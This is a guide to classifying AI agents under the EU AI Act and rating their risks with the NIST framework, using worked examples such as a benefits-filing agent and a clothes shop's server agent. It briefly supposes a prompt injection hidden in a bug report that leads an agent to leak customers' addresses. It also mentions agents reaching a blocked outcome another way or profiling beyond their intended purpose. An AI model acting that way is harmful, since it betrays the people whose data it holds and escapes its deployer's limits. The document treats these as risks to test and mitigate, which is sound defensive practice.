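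| 4. Employment | Recruitment; decisions on working terms, promotion or dismissal; assigning tasks based on behaviour or personal traits; monitoring and evaluating performance |
| 5. Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits; creditworthiness; risk and pricing in life and health insurance; emergency calls and dispatch |
| 6. Law enforcement | Assessing the risk of becoming a victim or of offending; polygraphs; reliability of evidence; profiling in investigations |
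| 7. Migration, asylum and border control | Polygraphs; risk assessment of travellers; examining asylum, visa and residence applications; identifying people |
| 8. Justice and democratic processes | Helping judges research and apply the law; influencing elections or how people vote |

An agent can work in one of these areas without being high-risk. For example, ordering paper for a school and booking meeting rooms for a court are not listed uses. The European Commission regards the list as exhaustive, so providers do not have to assess whether an unlisted use is similarly dangerous. They still need to read the listed uses closely, because the examples in the draft guidelines classify some almost identical-looking systems differently.

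#### Credit

A system that uses a person's income and payment history to score them for a mortgage decision is high-risk. According to the European Commission, a system that helps the same person fill in the application is not high-risk, even if it tells them how particular answers may affect their chance of approval. Such an assistant may need to know fairly well how the lender judges borrowers, but the distinction is that it supports the applicant and plays no part in the lender's formal assessment. This distinction would no longer hold if a bank's assistant also sent the loan officer its own estimate of the applicant.

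The classification also depends on the kind of credit. The Commission treats mortgages and ordinary loans as essential services, but not travel loans or premium credit cards. A system meant for both essential and non-essential credit is high-risk, so the provider of a general lending agent could rely on this distinction only if the agent were genuinely restricted to non-essential credit.

#### Public benefits and health services

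A public authority might use one agent to find people who need preventive care and another to send invitations for breast screening. The first can stay outside the listed high-risk use if nobody uses its results to influence people's access to care, such as by prioritising or excluding them. The second is high-risk if it also evaluates whether each person is eligible for screening. The European Commission treats it as high-risk even though the person never applied and the system is offering them a service. Reprogramming the first agent to remove ineligible people from the mailing list could be enough to make it high-risk too.

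A provider has to classify each use of an agent separately, even within the same area. For example, Annex III has an exception for systems whose main purpose is detecting financial fraud in credit, but none for detecting fraud in public benefits. A system that flags suspicious applications for sickness benefit is high-risk even if a case handler investigates every flag, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. A flagged borrower may face the same problems, so the difference comes more from the wording of the law than from the harm to the person.

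#### Critical infrastructure

The draft guidelines classify a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights as high-risk, but not one that analyses the same kind of data and only suggests improvements. This distinction is useful for agents because connecting the analysis to the lights could change the classification. However, even a system that controls the lights is high-risk only if its intended user is an operator that a member state has formally identified as critical. A provider may not know whether a customer has that status, and the European Commission points out that the provider can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway.

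The electricity examples are less convincing. The Commission counts a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdowns. It excludes a system that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check, because this only enriches the operator's decision. A control-room manager would probably struggle to tell the two apart. The final guidelines would be more helpful if they explained whether the difference depends on the importance of the function, other safeguards, or something else.

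The 2026 amendment makes this part of the draft less secure. The Commission focuses on whether a system directly protects the infrastructure, and it excludes a forecasting system whose errors could disrupt the electricity supply. But Article 6(1a) applies throughout the Act, and paragraph 1b, which qualifies it, includes systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. An authority could reasonably ask whether a power cut to homes or hospitals meets that description. Providers of grid agents should recheck this point when the Commission adopts the final text.

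#### Education

The European Commission distinguishes formative evaluation, which helps someone learn, from summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification. Only summative evaluation counts as evaluating learning outcomes under Annex III. A language app that corrects a student's pronunciation is therefore not high-risk if the feedback is only for practice, but a learning assistant that reports on a student's progress is high-risk if the teacher uses those reports to decide the final grade.

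A tutoring agent can cross this line without any change to the model or the exercises. Suppose a school buys an agent for homework practice, and the provider later connects it to the school's gradebook. If the provider promotes the connection as a way to calculate term grades from the agent's evaluations, the agent's intended purpose now includes summative evaluation. The listed use for monitoring cheating is similarly narrow, covering watching students during an online exam but not checking a finished essay for plagiarism.

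### Does autonomy make an agent high-risk?

Neither route to high-risk classification in Article 6 depends on how autonomous a system is. For Annex III, the European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether the system falls within a listed use. An agent is not high-risk simply because it can work without supervision, and adding a human reviewer does not take it out of a listed use.

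Annex III mostly covers specific decisions that affect people's rights and opportunities, so an agent that could do serious damage can still fall outside the high-risk category. An agent with full access to an online clothes shop's servers could rewrite the code, change prices and delete every order, but it probably isn't high-risk if the shop uses it only for ordinary maintenance. A simple program that gives a loan officer a score between 1 and 100 for each applicant is high-risk, even though it could cause far less damage.

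There is a reasonable case for classifying by purpose. A provider can decide before release that its product is for recruitment or lending, but the customer may change the agent's autonomy by switching an approval step on or off. If the category depended on that setting, it could change several times a day. The disadvantage is that a provider can complete the EU classification without considering the damage a badly supervised agent might do to a company's data or money. That risk belongs in the organisation's NIST rating.

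Autonomy can affect the classification indirectly if the listed use depends on what a system physically controls. For example, a traffic system that changes the lights has a safety function that one that only analyzes traffic lacks. Even there, the Commission looks at what the system does for safety and does not set a level of autonomy above which it becomes high-risk.

#### Adding new high-risk uses

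The Commission can add uses to Annex III through delegated acts, which change details of a law. The use must belong to one of the eight existing areas, and its risk must be at least as great as that of uses already listed. Article 7(2) contains eleven criteria for judging the risk. One is how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override a decision or recommendation that may lead to harm. Another is how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome.

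Agents could do badly on both criteria. For example, the Commission might consider adding agents that decide when to disconnect a household's electricity, since this would fit the area of essential services. It could not use this power to create a new area for autonomous software in general, which would require the legislators to amend the Act. The same criteria apply when the Commission considers removing a use, so a reliable way for people to override a system could count in favour of removal.

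The European Commission describes an annual review of the listed uses. An agent's provider should therefore repeat the Annex III test when the list changes, even if the agent has not changed.

#### Oversight and assessment

For high-risk systems, Article 14 ties the extent of human oversight to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A more autonomous agent may therefore need stronger controls than a less autonomous one in the same legal category.

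The 2026 amendment added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in a new Annex XIV, where Osborne Clarke's text lists it as a code under "emerging AI technologies". Assessment bodies use these codes to specify which types of system they are applying to assess. The code may affect which notified body can examine a high-risk agent, but it does not make any agent high-risk.

#### Models with systemic risk

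The model inside an agent has its own classification. Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, even if its training used less computation.

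For such a designation, the Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data and number of users. The criterion on capabilities covers autonomy, along with the model's ability to learn new tasks, its scalability and the tools it can access. A model that can plan and operate software on its own is therefore more likely to receive the designation than an otherwise similar model that only produces short answers. But the Act gives no score for autonomy and does not specify how much weight it should have.

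The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by deliberately trying to make it fail, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Building a dental booking agent on such a model does not by itself give a small firm these duties or make its agent a high-risk system.

### Transparency duties

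High-risk agents must meet Article 50, and other agents may have to as well. Its transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission had published guidelines on them only thirteen days earlier, according to *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026). Free and open-source systems have no general exemption from this article, although the Act exempts many of them from other rules.

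Article 50(1) covers AI systems intended to interact directly with people. The provider must design the system so that those people are informed that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The information must be clear, accessible and given no later than the first interaction. The dental booking agent should therefore identify itself as AI in its first message to a patient and should not sign as a human receptionist.

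The duty to disclose an AI system is harder to apply when an agent contacts people other than its user. Suppose a patient's private assistant emails a dental practice under the patient's name, and a receptionist replies without knowing that an AI system wrote the message. Article 50(1) refers to the people concerned, not only to users, so it seems to cover the receptionist. The provider might object that its assistant is intended to interact only with the patient, but that is difficult to maintain if the provider advertises that the assistant will write to dentists for its users. The duty falls on the provider, so it still applies when the patient uses the assistant privately. If the practice's own agent reads and answers the email, there is nobody at the practice to inform.

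Under Article 50(2), the provider must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a format that other software can detect. The marking must be as reliable as is technically feasible, taking cost into account. The duty does not apply to standard editing or to changes that do not substantially alter what the deployer supplied. This exception would normally cover an agent that corrects the spelling in a receptionist's email, but not one that composes the whole reply.

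Deployers have separate duties under Article 50. A company that uses an agent to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data must inform the people exposed to it. A deployer must also disclose deepfakes, such as a video that uses an artificial copy of a director's voice to announce the company's results.

The duty on published text is one of the few where removing a person from the process has a direct legal consequence. A deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must normally disclose that the text is artificial. It is exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A town council that lets an agent write and post flood warnings overnight must label them. If an employee checks each warning first and the council takes editorial responsibility, it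 can leave out the label, but the agent's provider must still include the machine-readable mark.

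## Claiming the exemption from high-risk status

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts an agent with a use listed in Annex III from high-risk status if it does no profiling and meets at least one of four conditions, all of which describe a minor role in a decision. The provider and deployer of an exempt system do not have the duties that come with high-risk status, but the provider must document its reasoning and register the system. The exemption does not cover systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1).

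The European Commission calls this exemption the "filter". The provider applies it to its own system, and no authority has to approve the result before the system goes on sale.

### The underlying test

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Under Recital 53, a system has no material influence if it does not affect the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. A program that puts a benefits application in the right folder passes this test, but one that warns the case officer that the applicant is probably lying does not, even if the officer sometimes disagrees.

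The European Commission treats the four conditions as exhaustive in paragraph 88 of its draft guidelines and allows no separate assessment of whether a system poses a significant risk. On this reading, a provider cannot claim the exemption by showing in some other way that its system is harmless, for example with a very low error rate, although the word "including" might suggest that it could. The reading can also help a provider, because a system that meets a condition may qualify even though some risk remains. However, the Commission wants the conditions interpreted narrowly and in light of the material influence test, so a provider would struggle to rely on the wording of a condition if its system clearly affected the outcome.

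### The four conditions

Suppose a town council wants an agent to help with applications for housing benefit. Evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits is an Annex III use case, so the agent's provider needs the exemption to stay out of the high-risk category. Whether the provider can claim it depends on which parts of the work the agent does.

#### A narrow procedural task

The first condition covers tasks such as turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system sorts school applications by the grade or level the applicant requested. It qualifies because it uses information in the application and does not evaluate anyone's suitability. A system that scores or ranks material, or labels it "useful" or "less useful" for the person making the assessment,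 does not qualify because it makes a value judgement about the data.

The council's agent could file payslips and tenancy agreements in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. The provider would have to stop it from ranking or hiding documents, commenting on their credibility or suggesting what the officer should do next. The Commission also accepts a system that flags incomplete forms so that they can go back to the applicant. An agent needs clear limits on this task, since a missing signature is easy to define, but returning a form because a payslip looks doubtful already involves judging the evidence.

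The condition can also cover writing. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm analysis, gives the Commission's example of a system that generates job descriptions from inputs a recruiter has already defined. The case for exemption would be much weaker if an agent chose the required qualifications itself, because it would then influence who could get the job.

#### An improvement to completed human work

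Under the second condition, the system must improve the result of an activity that a person has already completed. The European Commission stresses that the legislators chose the word "improve" instead of "review". A system can qualify if it flags errors or contradictions in a finished piece of work, but not if it checks a person's decision or plan and provides a substantially different solution.

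The council's agent could therefore make a decision letter easier to read after the officer has decided the case. It could not draft the decision for the officer to sign, because there would be no completed human work to improve. The provider should prevent the agent from changing the outcome, the reasons or the amount of benefit in the letter.

Errors in the amount are a difficult case because the Commission says that an improvement should not change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position, and correcting a wrong sum does. The two statements are compatible if the agent only points out the error and the officer works out the correction. The Commission seems to mean this, although it doesn't say so explicitly.

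#### A comparison with past decisions

The third condition allows a system to look for patterns in past decisions, or for decisions that depart from them. Recital 53 gives the example of checking a teacher's grading for inconsistencies. This condition gives the system a larger role than the other conditions do, because its findings may lead a person to change an earlier assessment. The European Commission therefore sets three limits. The human assessment must already be complete, the system may only compare it with earlier decisions, and nobody may replace or change the assessment based on the system's findings without proper human review.

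A proper review considers both the evidence behind the original assessment and the system's findings. The system should give information about a discrepancy, not just warn that one exists.

A system that analyses completed eligibility checks for quality assurance can qualify for the exemption. The Commission's example of a system that does not qualify is a recruitment system that looks for departures from past decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The first function alone might have met the condition, but the second is profiling, which disqualifies the system.

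The council would have to keep its agent away from cases that an officer has not yet assessed. The agent also could not reopen a case by itself, or propose a new outcome using criteria derived from old decisions. A monthly report on inconsistent decisions would be acceptable, provided it did not rank the officers.

#### A preparatory task

The fourth condition covers work done before an assessment begins, such as indexing, searching, processing and linking files. A narrow procedural task can take place before or during the assessment, so an early filing task can meet both conditions. According to the European Commission, the decisive factors for a preparatory task are its role in the process and how close it is to the final human decision.

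The Commission accepts the exemption for a system that provides an official with references to the relevant law, information on jurisdiction and perhaps internal guidelines, because this is general information that does not evaluate the case. A system intended to produce a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case does not qualify, because it plays a decisive role.

Search is harder to classify for an agent than for an ordinary database. If the officer asks for every document containing the word "rent", the agent only has to find them, but if the officer asks for the five that matter most, it has to judge their relevance, which looks very much like labelling them useful or less useful. Summaries raise the same difficulty, because an agent could influence the decision without recommending anything, for example by leaving out an applicant's explanation for a gap in her income. A provider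 that wants the exemption would be safer limiting the agent to search rules it can state in advance and making sure the officer still sees the complete file.

#### Agents with several tasks

The council might want one agent to do all of this work. The provider can rely on more than one condition, but it should check every task that is part of the listed use. A single feature that recommends approval or refusal would probably lose the agent its exemption, even if the rest of its work is clerical.

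The conditions legally depend on what the provider intends the system to do, but in practice an instruction not to reject applications is weak evidence if the agent has permission to close cases. It is better to remove the permission and then test whether the agent can get the same result another way, such as by emailing the applicant that the application has failed.

### When profiling removes the exemption

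An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, and the European Commission divides it into three elements, all of which must be present:

- There is some form of automated processing.
- The processing uses personal data.
- Its objective is to evaluate personal aspects of a natural person.

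AI systems always meet the first element, and most agents that handle applications meet the second, so the argument will usually be about evaluation. Evaluation normally means analysing or predicting something about a person, such as their performance at work, economic situation, health, interests, reliability or movements. Simply grouping people by age, sex or height is profiling only if the purpose is to draw conclusions about them.

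For example, a customs system that assesses the risk of a consignment from its route, contents and container number is not profiling, because it evaluates the goods. The council's agent may read an applicant's date of birth to file a document. But if it uses the same file to predict whether she will report a future pay rise, it is profiling her, because it is evaluating her reliability.

In Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, the four conditions depend on what the provider intends a system to do, but the profiling rule applies if the system "performs" profiling. The European Commission, however, tells providers to check whether the system is "intended to be used" to evaluate personal aspects. The difference could matter for an agent that does more than its provider planned. If the filing agent started adding notes such as "often late, may be unreliable" to applicants' records, the provider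 could say that it never intended this, but the Act's wording gives an authority good reason to reject that defence. Anyone relying on the exemption should test for such notes and inspect the agent's stored memory.

The recruiter example shows that the person profiled can be someone other than the person whose case is being considered. An agent that remembers an officer's preference for short summaries has probably just stored a setting. If it infers from her past decisions that she is lenient and adapts its work accordingly, it is much closer to profiling her.

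Profiling alone doesn't make a system high-risk. A shopping agent that predicts which shoes a customer will like profiles the customer, but Annex III doesn't list this use, so the provider doesn't need the exemption.

### Why adding a human reviewer is not enough

Under paragraph 70 of the European Commission's draft, an approval step does not change a system's purpose, so an agent is not low-risk merely because a person approves its output, though providers often describe it that way. Article 14 also requires human oversight for high-risk systems. If having a reviewer were enough to exempt a system, a provider could escape the high-risk duties by fulfilling one of them.

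There is also a practical reason. If the council's agent recommended a decision on 200 applications a day, an officer working eight hours would have less than two and a half minutes for each. She might approve most of them without opening the file. Even a careful officer would start from the agent's recommendation, which could influence the outcome.

Under paragraph 71, a provider can use human involvement as evidence that the agent's own task is narrowly procedural or preparatory, or only improves work that a person has completed. But the provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". For pattern detection, the condition already requires proper human review.

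The useful evidence therefore shows how the agent and the officer divide the work. If the officer reads the original documents, applies the law and writes the reasons, this supports the claim that an agent retrieving legal provisions only prepares her assessment. A log of her clicking "approve" on every recommendation does not support it, because the recommendations show that the agent was evaluating cases. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, likewise concludes that human involvement can indicate that an exemption applies but doesn't automatically rule out high-risk classification.

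### Agents as parts of a larger system

A component that would qualify for the exemption on its own can lose it when it is part of a larger system. Two paragraphs of the draft guidelines address this, and the difference between them could affect many agents.

Under the combined-system rule in paragraph 75, agents lose the exemption if their linked actions or components "serve in conjunction an intended high-risk purpose".

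Paragraph 90 also denies the exemption to a component of a complex system that materially influences an individual decision in a high-risk use case. After an "or", it adds any system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without mentioning influence on a decision. Read literally, this would deny the exemption to every component of an agentic system, including one that only sorts documents.

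The literal reading has some support, because the European Commission didn't need the extra alternative if it wanted only to repeat the rule in paragraph 75. The Commission might also believe that the combined behaviour of agents is too unpredictable for an exemption that relies on the provider's own judgement.

However, the rest of the text better supports the narrower reading. Paragraph 90 refers back to paragraph 72, which concerns natural persons, not agents. The intended reference is almost certainly paragraph 75, which requires a joint high-risk purpose. Paragraph 76 also still allows the exemption for genuinely separable procedural and preparatory functions. Article 6(3) itself excludes profiling but does not mention agents, and non-binding guidelines cannot add a second exclusion to the law. Freshfields also reads the limit narrowly, applying it where the combined purpose or joint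 outputs materially influence an individual decision.

The difference would matter to a school that uses two agents to organise applications, one to read scanned forms and the other to file them by the grade requested. Neither agent evaluates applicants, and together they do only clerical work. Under the narrower reading, they can be exempt, like the single sorting system in the Commission's example. Under the literal reading, they are high-risk because of how the provider built them, even though a conventional program could do the same job and be exempt.

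A supplier could have a worse problem if customers' agents used its document sorter as a tool. Under the literal reading, the sorter might lose its exemption when a customer connected it to an agent, perhaps without the supplier's knowledge. Under the narrower reading, the supplier would at least have to ask whether the sorter was genuinely separable and what its output was for. A supplier that relies on the narrower reading should explain why in its assessment and check whether the Commission corrects paragraph 90 in the final guidelines.

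### The dispute over strictness

Wilson Sonsini concludes from the draft's examples that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk regime broadly. A provider could reasonably object that Article 6(3) is meant to exempt systems that pose no significant risk, and that the draft doesn't let providers prove directly that their systems pose none. For example, a search agent that picks out the most relevant pages might save officials hours and rarely affect an outcome, but still not qualify for the exemption because it makes a value judgement about documents.

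The European Commission argues mainly that exceptions to rules protecting fundamental rights must be interpreted narrowly. Its concern about split systems also supports a narrow reading. The case for strictness is stronger because providers assess themselves and have an obvious interest in finding their products exempt. People affected by an exempt system would also lose protections such as the Article 86 right to an explanation of a decision, which applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system.

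The strict approach seems justified for agents that select or evaluate material about a particular person, but it is much harder to defend for clerical agents that merely happen to work together.

The Act also lets the Commission correct the conditions if they prove too strict or too lenient. Under Article 6(6), the Commission may add or modify conditions if there is concrete and reliable evidence that some Annex III systems pose no significant risk. Under Article 6(7), it must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that the deletion is necessary to maintain protection. No change may reduce the overall level of protection. This suggests that providers with good evidence that some search agents are harmless should give it to the Commission instead of stretching the existing conditions to cover them.

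### Documenting and registering the claim

Under Article 6(4), the provider must document its assessment before it places the system on the market or puts it into service. The European Commission expects four items, which the provider of an agent that only files documents for the council could complete as follows:

| Required description | Example for the filing agent |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Files documents from housing benefit applicants in six fixed folders, according to document type |
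| Why the system falls within Annex III | The council uses it as part of evaluating people's eligibility for an essential public benefit |
| Which condition applies, and why | Narrow procedural task: it does not rank, hide or comment on documents, and officers see the whole file |
| Why there is no profiling | It reads personal data to identify the type of document but does not evaluate applicants or officers |

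The provider must give the assessment to a national authority on request. It would be sensible for the provider to attach the agent's list of permissions and its test results, because otherwise the four descriptions are supported only by the statements of the company that benefits from the exemption. The provider should also repeat the assessment when it gives the agent a new tool or feature.

Before release, the provider must also register itself and the system in the EU database under Article 49(2). The 2026 amendment kept this duty but shortened the form. The entry now contains:

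- the contact details of the provider, and of any representative or other person who submits the information for it;
- the system's trade name and any other reference needed to identify it;
- its intended purpose;
- the condition or conditions on which the provider relies;
- its status, such as whether it is on the market or the provider has recalled it.

The provider no longer has to submit a short summary of its grounds or list the member states where the system is available. Recital 22 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that registration remains crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but that the requirements should be more proportionate. The change saves providers little work, because they still need the full reasoning for their own assessment. It makes the database considerably less useful to outsiders, who can see that a provider claims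 its system performs a "narrow procedural task" but can't see the grounds for that claim.

Entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are in a restricted section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. These entries do not include the condition the provider relies on to claim the exemption.

The European Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy. An entry shows that the provider has claimed the exemption, not that anyone has approved the claim. A council buying a benefits agent should therefore ask the provider for the assessment and compare it with the permissions the council plans to give the agent.

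### What authorities can do about a wrong claim

A market surveillance authority must evaluate an exempted system if it has sufficient reason to think that the system is high-risk. That reason could come from the database, which authorities may use for their checks, or from a complaint, which anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may make under Article 85. The Commission's AI Office will be the responsible authority for many agents. It generally supervises a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its general-purpose AI model, although national authorities remain responsible for some sectors.

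Under Article 80, the authority must base its evaluation on the conditions in Article 6(3) and on the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines therefore have a formal role in enforcement, even though they do not bind the courts, and careless wording in them, such as in paragraph 90, could cause serious problems for a provider.

If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, Osborne Clarke's text sets out what follows:

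1. The authority requires the provider to bring the system into compliance and take corrective action, and may set a deadline.
2. If people use the system in other member states, the authority informs them and the Commission of its findings and of what it has required.
3. The provider corrects all the systems concerned that it has made available in the EU, not only those in the country that investigated.
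4. If the provider misses the deadline, it faces fines, and the authority can restrict the system or withdraw it from the market.

A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk requirements faces fines even if it later corrects the problem. Article 80 doesn't impose this immediate penalty for an honest mistake, so the authority may have to decide what the provider knew when it claimed the exemption. A dated assessment that describes the agent accurately would help an honest provider. But the assessment could help prove circumvention if it describes a filing tool while the sales brochure promises to identify "weak applications".

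## Rating the agent with the NIST framework

The AI RMF has no high-risk category. Govern 6.2, on contingency plans for failures in third-party systems, uses the phrase "high-risk" without defining it. NIST also leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. An organisation that wants to rate its agent as low, medium or high risk therefore has to do so itself, using the outcomes listed under Map, Measure and Manage.

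The agent that maintains an online clothes shop's servers is a good example because it could delete every order, yet it is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. Suppose the shop takes 2,000 orders a day, averaging €50 each. The agent has full access to the servers, reads customers' bug reports, and completes about 20 maintenance tasks a day. The rating below follows NIST's steps, using invented estimates.

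### Context and risk tolerance

Under Map 1, the organisation records what the agent is for, who will use it, where it will run, which laws apply and what good or harm it might do. The written description of the agent already covers most of this, but it usually omits the business value of using an agent at all (Map 1.4) and the organisation's risk tolerance (Map 1.5).

NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. If a law, regulator or professional body has set a limit, the organisation should follow it. Otherwise it should define a reasonable tolerance. The AI Act's requirements for a high-risk agent therefore apply however much risk the provider is willing to take.

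"We take data loss very seriously" is not much use as a statement of tolerance, because nobody could tell whether the agent exceeds it. The clothes shop might write this instead:

- The agent's mistakes may cost up to €20,000 in an average year.
- A director must approve any single risk that the shop rates as high.
- The agent must have no way to destroy orders that nobody could restore.

It is better to write down the risk limit before estimating any risks, because a team that has spent six months building an agent will be tempted to set the limit just above whatever the agent scores.

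The shop sets the risk tolerance, but its customers bear some of the risk. NIST acknowledges that specifying risk tolerances for AI is still an unresolved problem, so a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable in some contexts. A clothes shop can probably set a workable tolerance, but it is harder to set one for an agent that could injure people who never agreed to its use.

### Estimating likelihood and magnitude

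In Map 5.1, the central step of the method, the organisation estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified. NIST suggests basing the estimates on the expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the team. The organisation should include benefits as well as harms, because it will later have to decide whether the agent is worth its risks.

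The action inventory is the natural place to start. For each action, the shop can ask what would happen if the agent did it wrongly, at the wrong time or because an attacker wanted it to. The shop might find four risks worth rating:

- A faulty code change stops the checkout for a quarter of an hour.
- The agent enters a wrong price, which loses €20 on every order.
- The agent deletes the order database together with its backups.
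- An attacker hides instructions in a bug report, and the agent follows them and sends out customers' names and addresses.

The magnitude of the second risk depends on how soon somebody notices. If the wrong price affects every order, the shop loses about €400 in 15 minutes, €10,000 in six hours and €80,000 over a weekend. The same agent can therefore be a larger risk when it works unsupervised on Saturday night than on Monday morning, even if it is no more likely to make the mistake.

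The magnitude of harm includes more than costs to the shop, because NIST counts harm to individuals, groups, communities, society and the environment as well as to organisations. Suppose one of the leaked addresses belongs to a woman who is hiding from a violent former partner. She could be in serious danger without the shop ever hearing about it, and a scale that measures only money would miss this harm because it would not appear in the shop's accounts.

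### Turning the estimates into levels

NIST does not provide a scale for combining likelihood and magnitude, so any scale is the organisation's own. The shop could use this one:

| How often | Minor: about €1,000 | Moderate: about €10,000 | Serious: about €100,000 | Severe: about €1 million, or grave harm to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times a year | Medium | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
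| Once a year | Low | Medium | High | Unacceptable |
| Once in ten years | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Once in a hundred years | Low | Low | Low | High |

The levels mostly follow the average loss per year. A loss of €1,000 ten times a year and a loss of €100,000 once in ten years both average €10,000 a year, so both are medium. The exception is the bottom right corner. A €1 million loss once in a hundred years has the same average, but it is rated high because the shop might not survive such a loss, and because averaging over many years does not lessen the harm to a person who is gravely hurt.

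Many organisations number the rows and columns and multiply the two numbers, which is simple but can mislead. If both scales run from 1 to 4 and each step is ten times the one before, a severe event once in a hundred years scores 1 × 4 = 4, while a serious event once in ten years scores 2 × 3 = 6. The rarer, more destructive event scores lower even though the average loss is the same. Adding the numbers works better on scales like these and gives 5 for both events. A table that uses words instead of numbers avoids the arithmetic and makes it easier to see where the organisation has made an exception.

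The shop's first ratings might be as follows.

| Risk | How often | Magnitude | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout stops for a quarter of an hour | Ten times a year | Minor | Medium |
| Wrong price for six hours | Once a year | Moderate | Medium |
| Orders and backups deleted | Once in ten years | Severe | High |
| Customers' addresses leaked | Once a year | Severe | Unacceptable |

The ratings are useful for comparing risks within one organisation, but a buyer can learn almost nothing from "medium risk" in a sales brochure unless the seller also supplies the scale.

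### Testing the estimates

So far the shop has only guessed how often things will go wrong. Under Measure, it tests the agent in conditions similar to those the agent will work in, starting with the most significant risks. NIST wants regular assessments to involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the agent. It also warns that laboratory results may differ from those in real use.

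Testing measures frequent errors well but gives much weaker evidence about rare disasters. If the agent breaks the checkout in six of 300 trial tasks on a copy of the shop, the shop can estimate reasonably well how often this will happen in use. When a failure never occurs in a set of independent trials, a common rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of trials to get the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence. After 300 clean trials, that is 1%. The shop's agent carries out 7,300 tasks a year, so even a perfect test result would be compatible with 73 failures a year. To show by testing alone that the agent will delete the database no more than once in ten years, the shop would need about 219,000 clean, realistic trials.

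No shop will do that. An estimate of "once in ten years" for an agent with full access must therefore rest on something else, such as a permission the agent lacks or a backup it cannot reach. An organisation that cannot identify such a barrier should probably choose a higher likelihood.

Measure 1.1 requires the organisation to document the risks that it will not or cannot measure. NIST adds that a risk that is hard to measure is not necessarily high or low. For an agent, this matters most for tool combinations that it could use but nobody has tried. The shop should keep those combinations in its record, marked as unmeasured, instead of giving them a low score because no test produced a problem.

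### Deciding whether to proceed

After the Map stage, when the organisation understands the context but has measured little, NIST expects an initial decision on whether to go ahead. Manage 1.1 then calls for a fuller decision on whether the agent achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should continue. Manage 2.1 adds a comparison with non-AI alternatives. The shop might find that a conventional script could install the weekly security updates, which would reduce the agent's workload and the number of things that could go wrong.

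The framework's closest equivalent to a prohibition applies to unacceptable risk. NIST gives three examples: serious harm is about to happen, serious harm is already happening, or there is a risk of catastrophe. In such cases "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. A safe stop matters for agents because interrupting one mid-task can itself cause harm. For example, stopping the shop's agent halfway through moving the order database to a new server could lose orders.

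The leaked addresses are unacceptable on the shop's own scale, so the shop should not release the agent in its present form. It can still change the agent and try again. NIST lists the decision to proceed before the treatment of risks, but Measure 2.6 requires the residual risk of a system about to go into use to be within the tolerance. An organisation can show this only once the treatment is in place, so it will go through the steps at least twice. NIST calls the process iterative.

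#### Which systems deserve attention first

An organisation with many agents has to decide which to assess first. NIST recommends the most urgent and thorough treatment for the highest risks in a given context, and for any safety risk that could cause serious injury or death. It also suggests a higher initial priority for systems whose outputs affect people directly or indirectly, and for systems trained on large amounts of sensitive or protected data, such as personal information. Systems that interact only with other computer systems and were trained on non-sensitive data may get a lower initial priority.

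This last distinction does not fit agents well. The clothes shop's agent mostly interacts with servers, and its model may not have been trained on any customer data, but the agent can read customers' addresses whenever it opens the database. It makes more sense to consider the data an agent can access while running. NIST also cautions that systems that never deal with people can still have downstream effects on safety or society, which supports this approach.

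### Treating the risks and recording what remains

Manage 1.2 ranks risks by impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available. For the high-priority ones, Manage 1.3 allows four kinds of response: the organisation can mitigate a risk, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. The shop might begin with the leak and work down:

1. It avoids the leak of addresses by removing the agent's access to customer data and giving it a copy of the database with invented customers. The agent could still leak some of the shop's code, which the shop rates as a moderate loss once in ten years.
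2. It mitigates the deletion of orders by keeping backups in a separate account that the agent cannot enter. A deletion is just as likely as before, but now costs a few hours' work and some lost sales.
3. It mitigates the pricing error by blocking any change of more than 5% unless an employee approves it. A wrong price may still slip through once a year, but with a minor loss.
4. It accepts the checkout failures, because its human developers broke the checkout about as often last year.

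The last decision depends on a comparison with people, which NIST calls the human baseline. NIST warns that such baselines are hard to establish because AI systems carry out different tasks than people do, and perform tasks differently. The shop's comparison is fair only if the agent's failures last about as long as the developers' did and are as easy to repair.

The shop could also buy insurance, which would transfer part of the cost of a leak. But the insurer would pay the shop, and the woman whose address became public would be no safer. Having insurance is therefore no reason for the shop to lower the magnitude it assigns to a risk to its customers.

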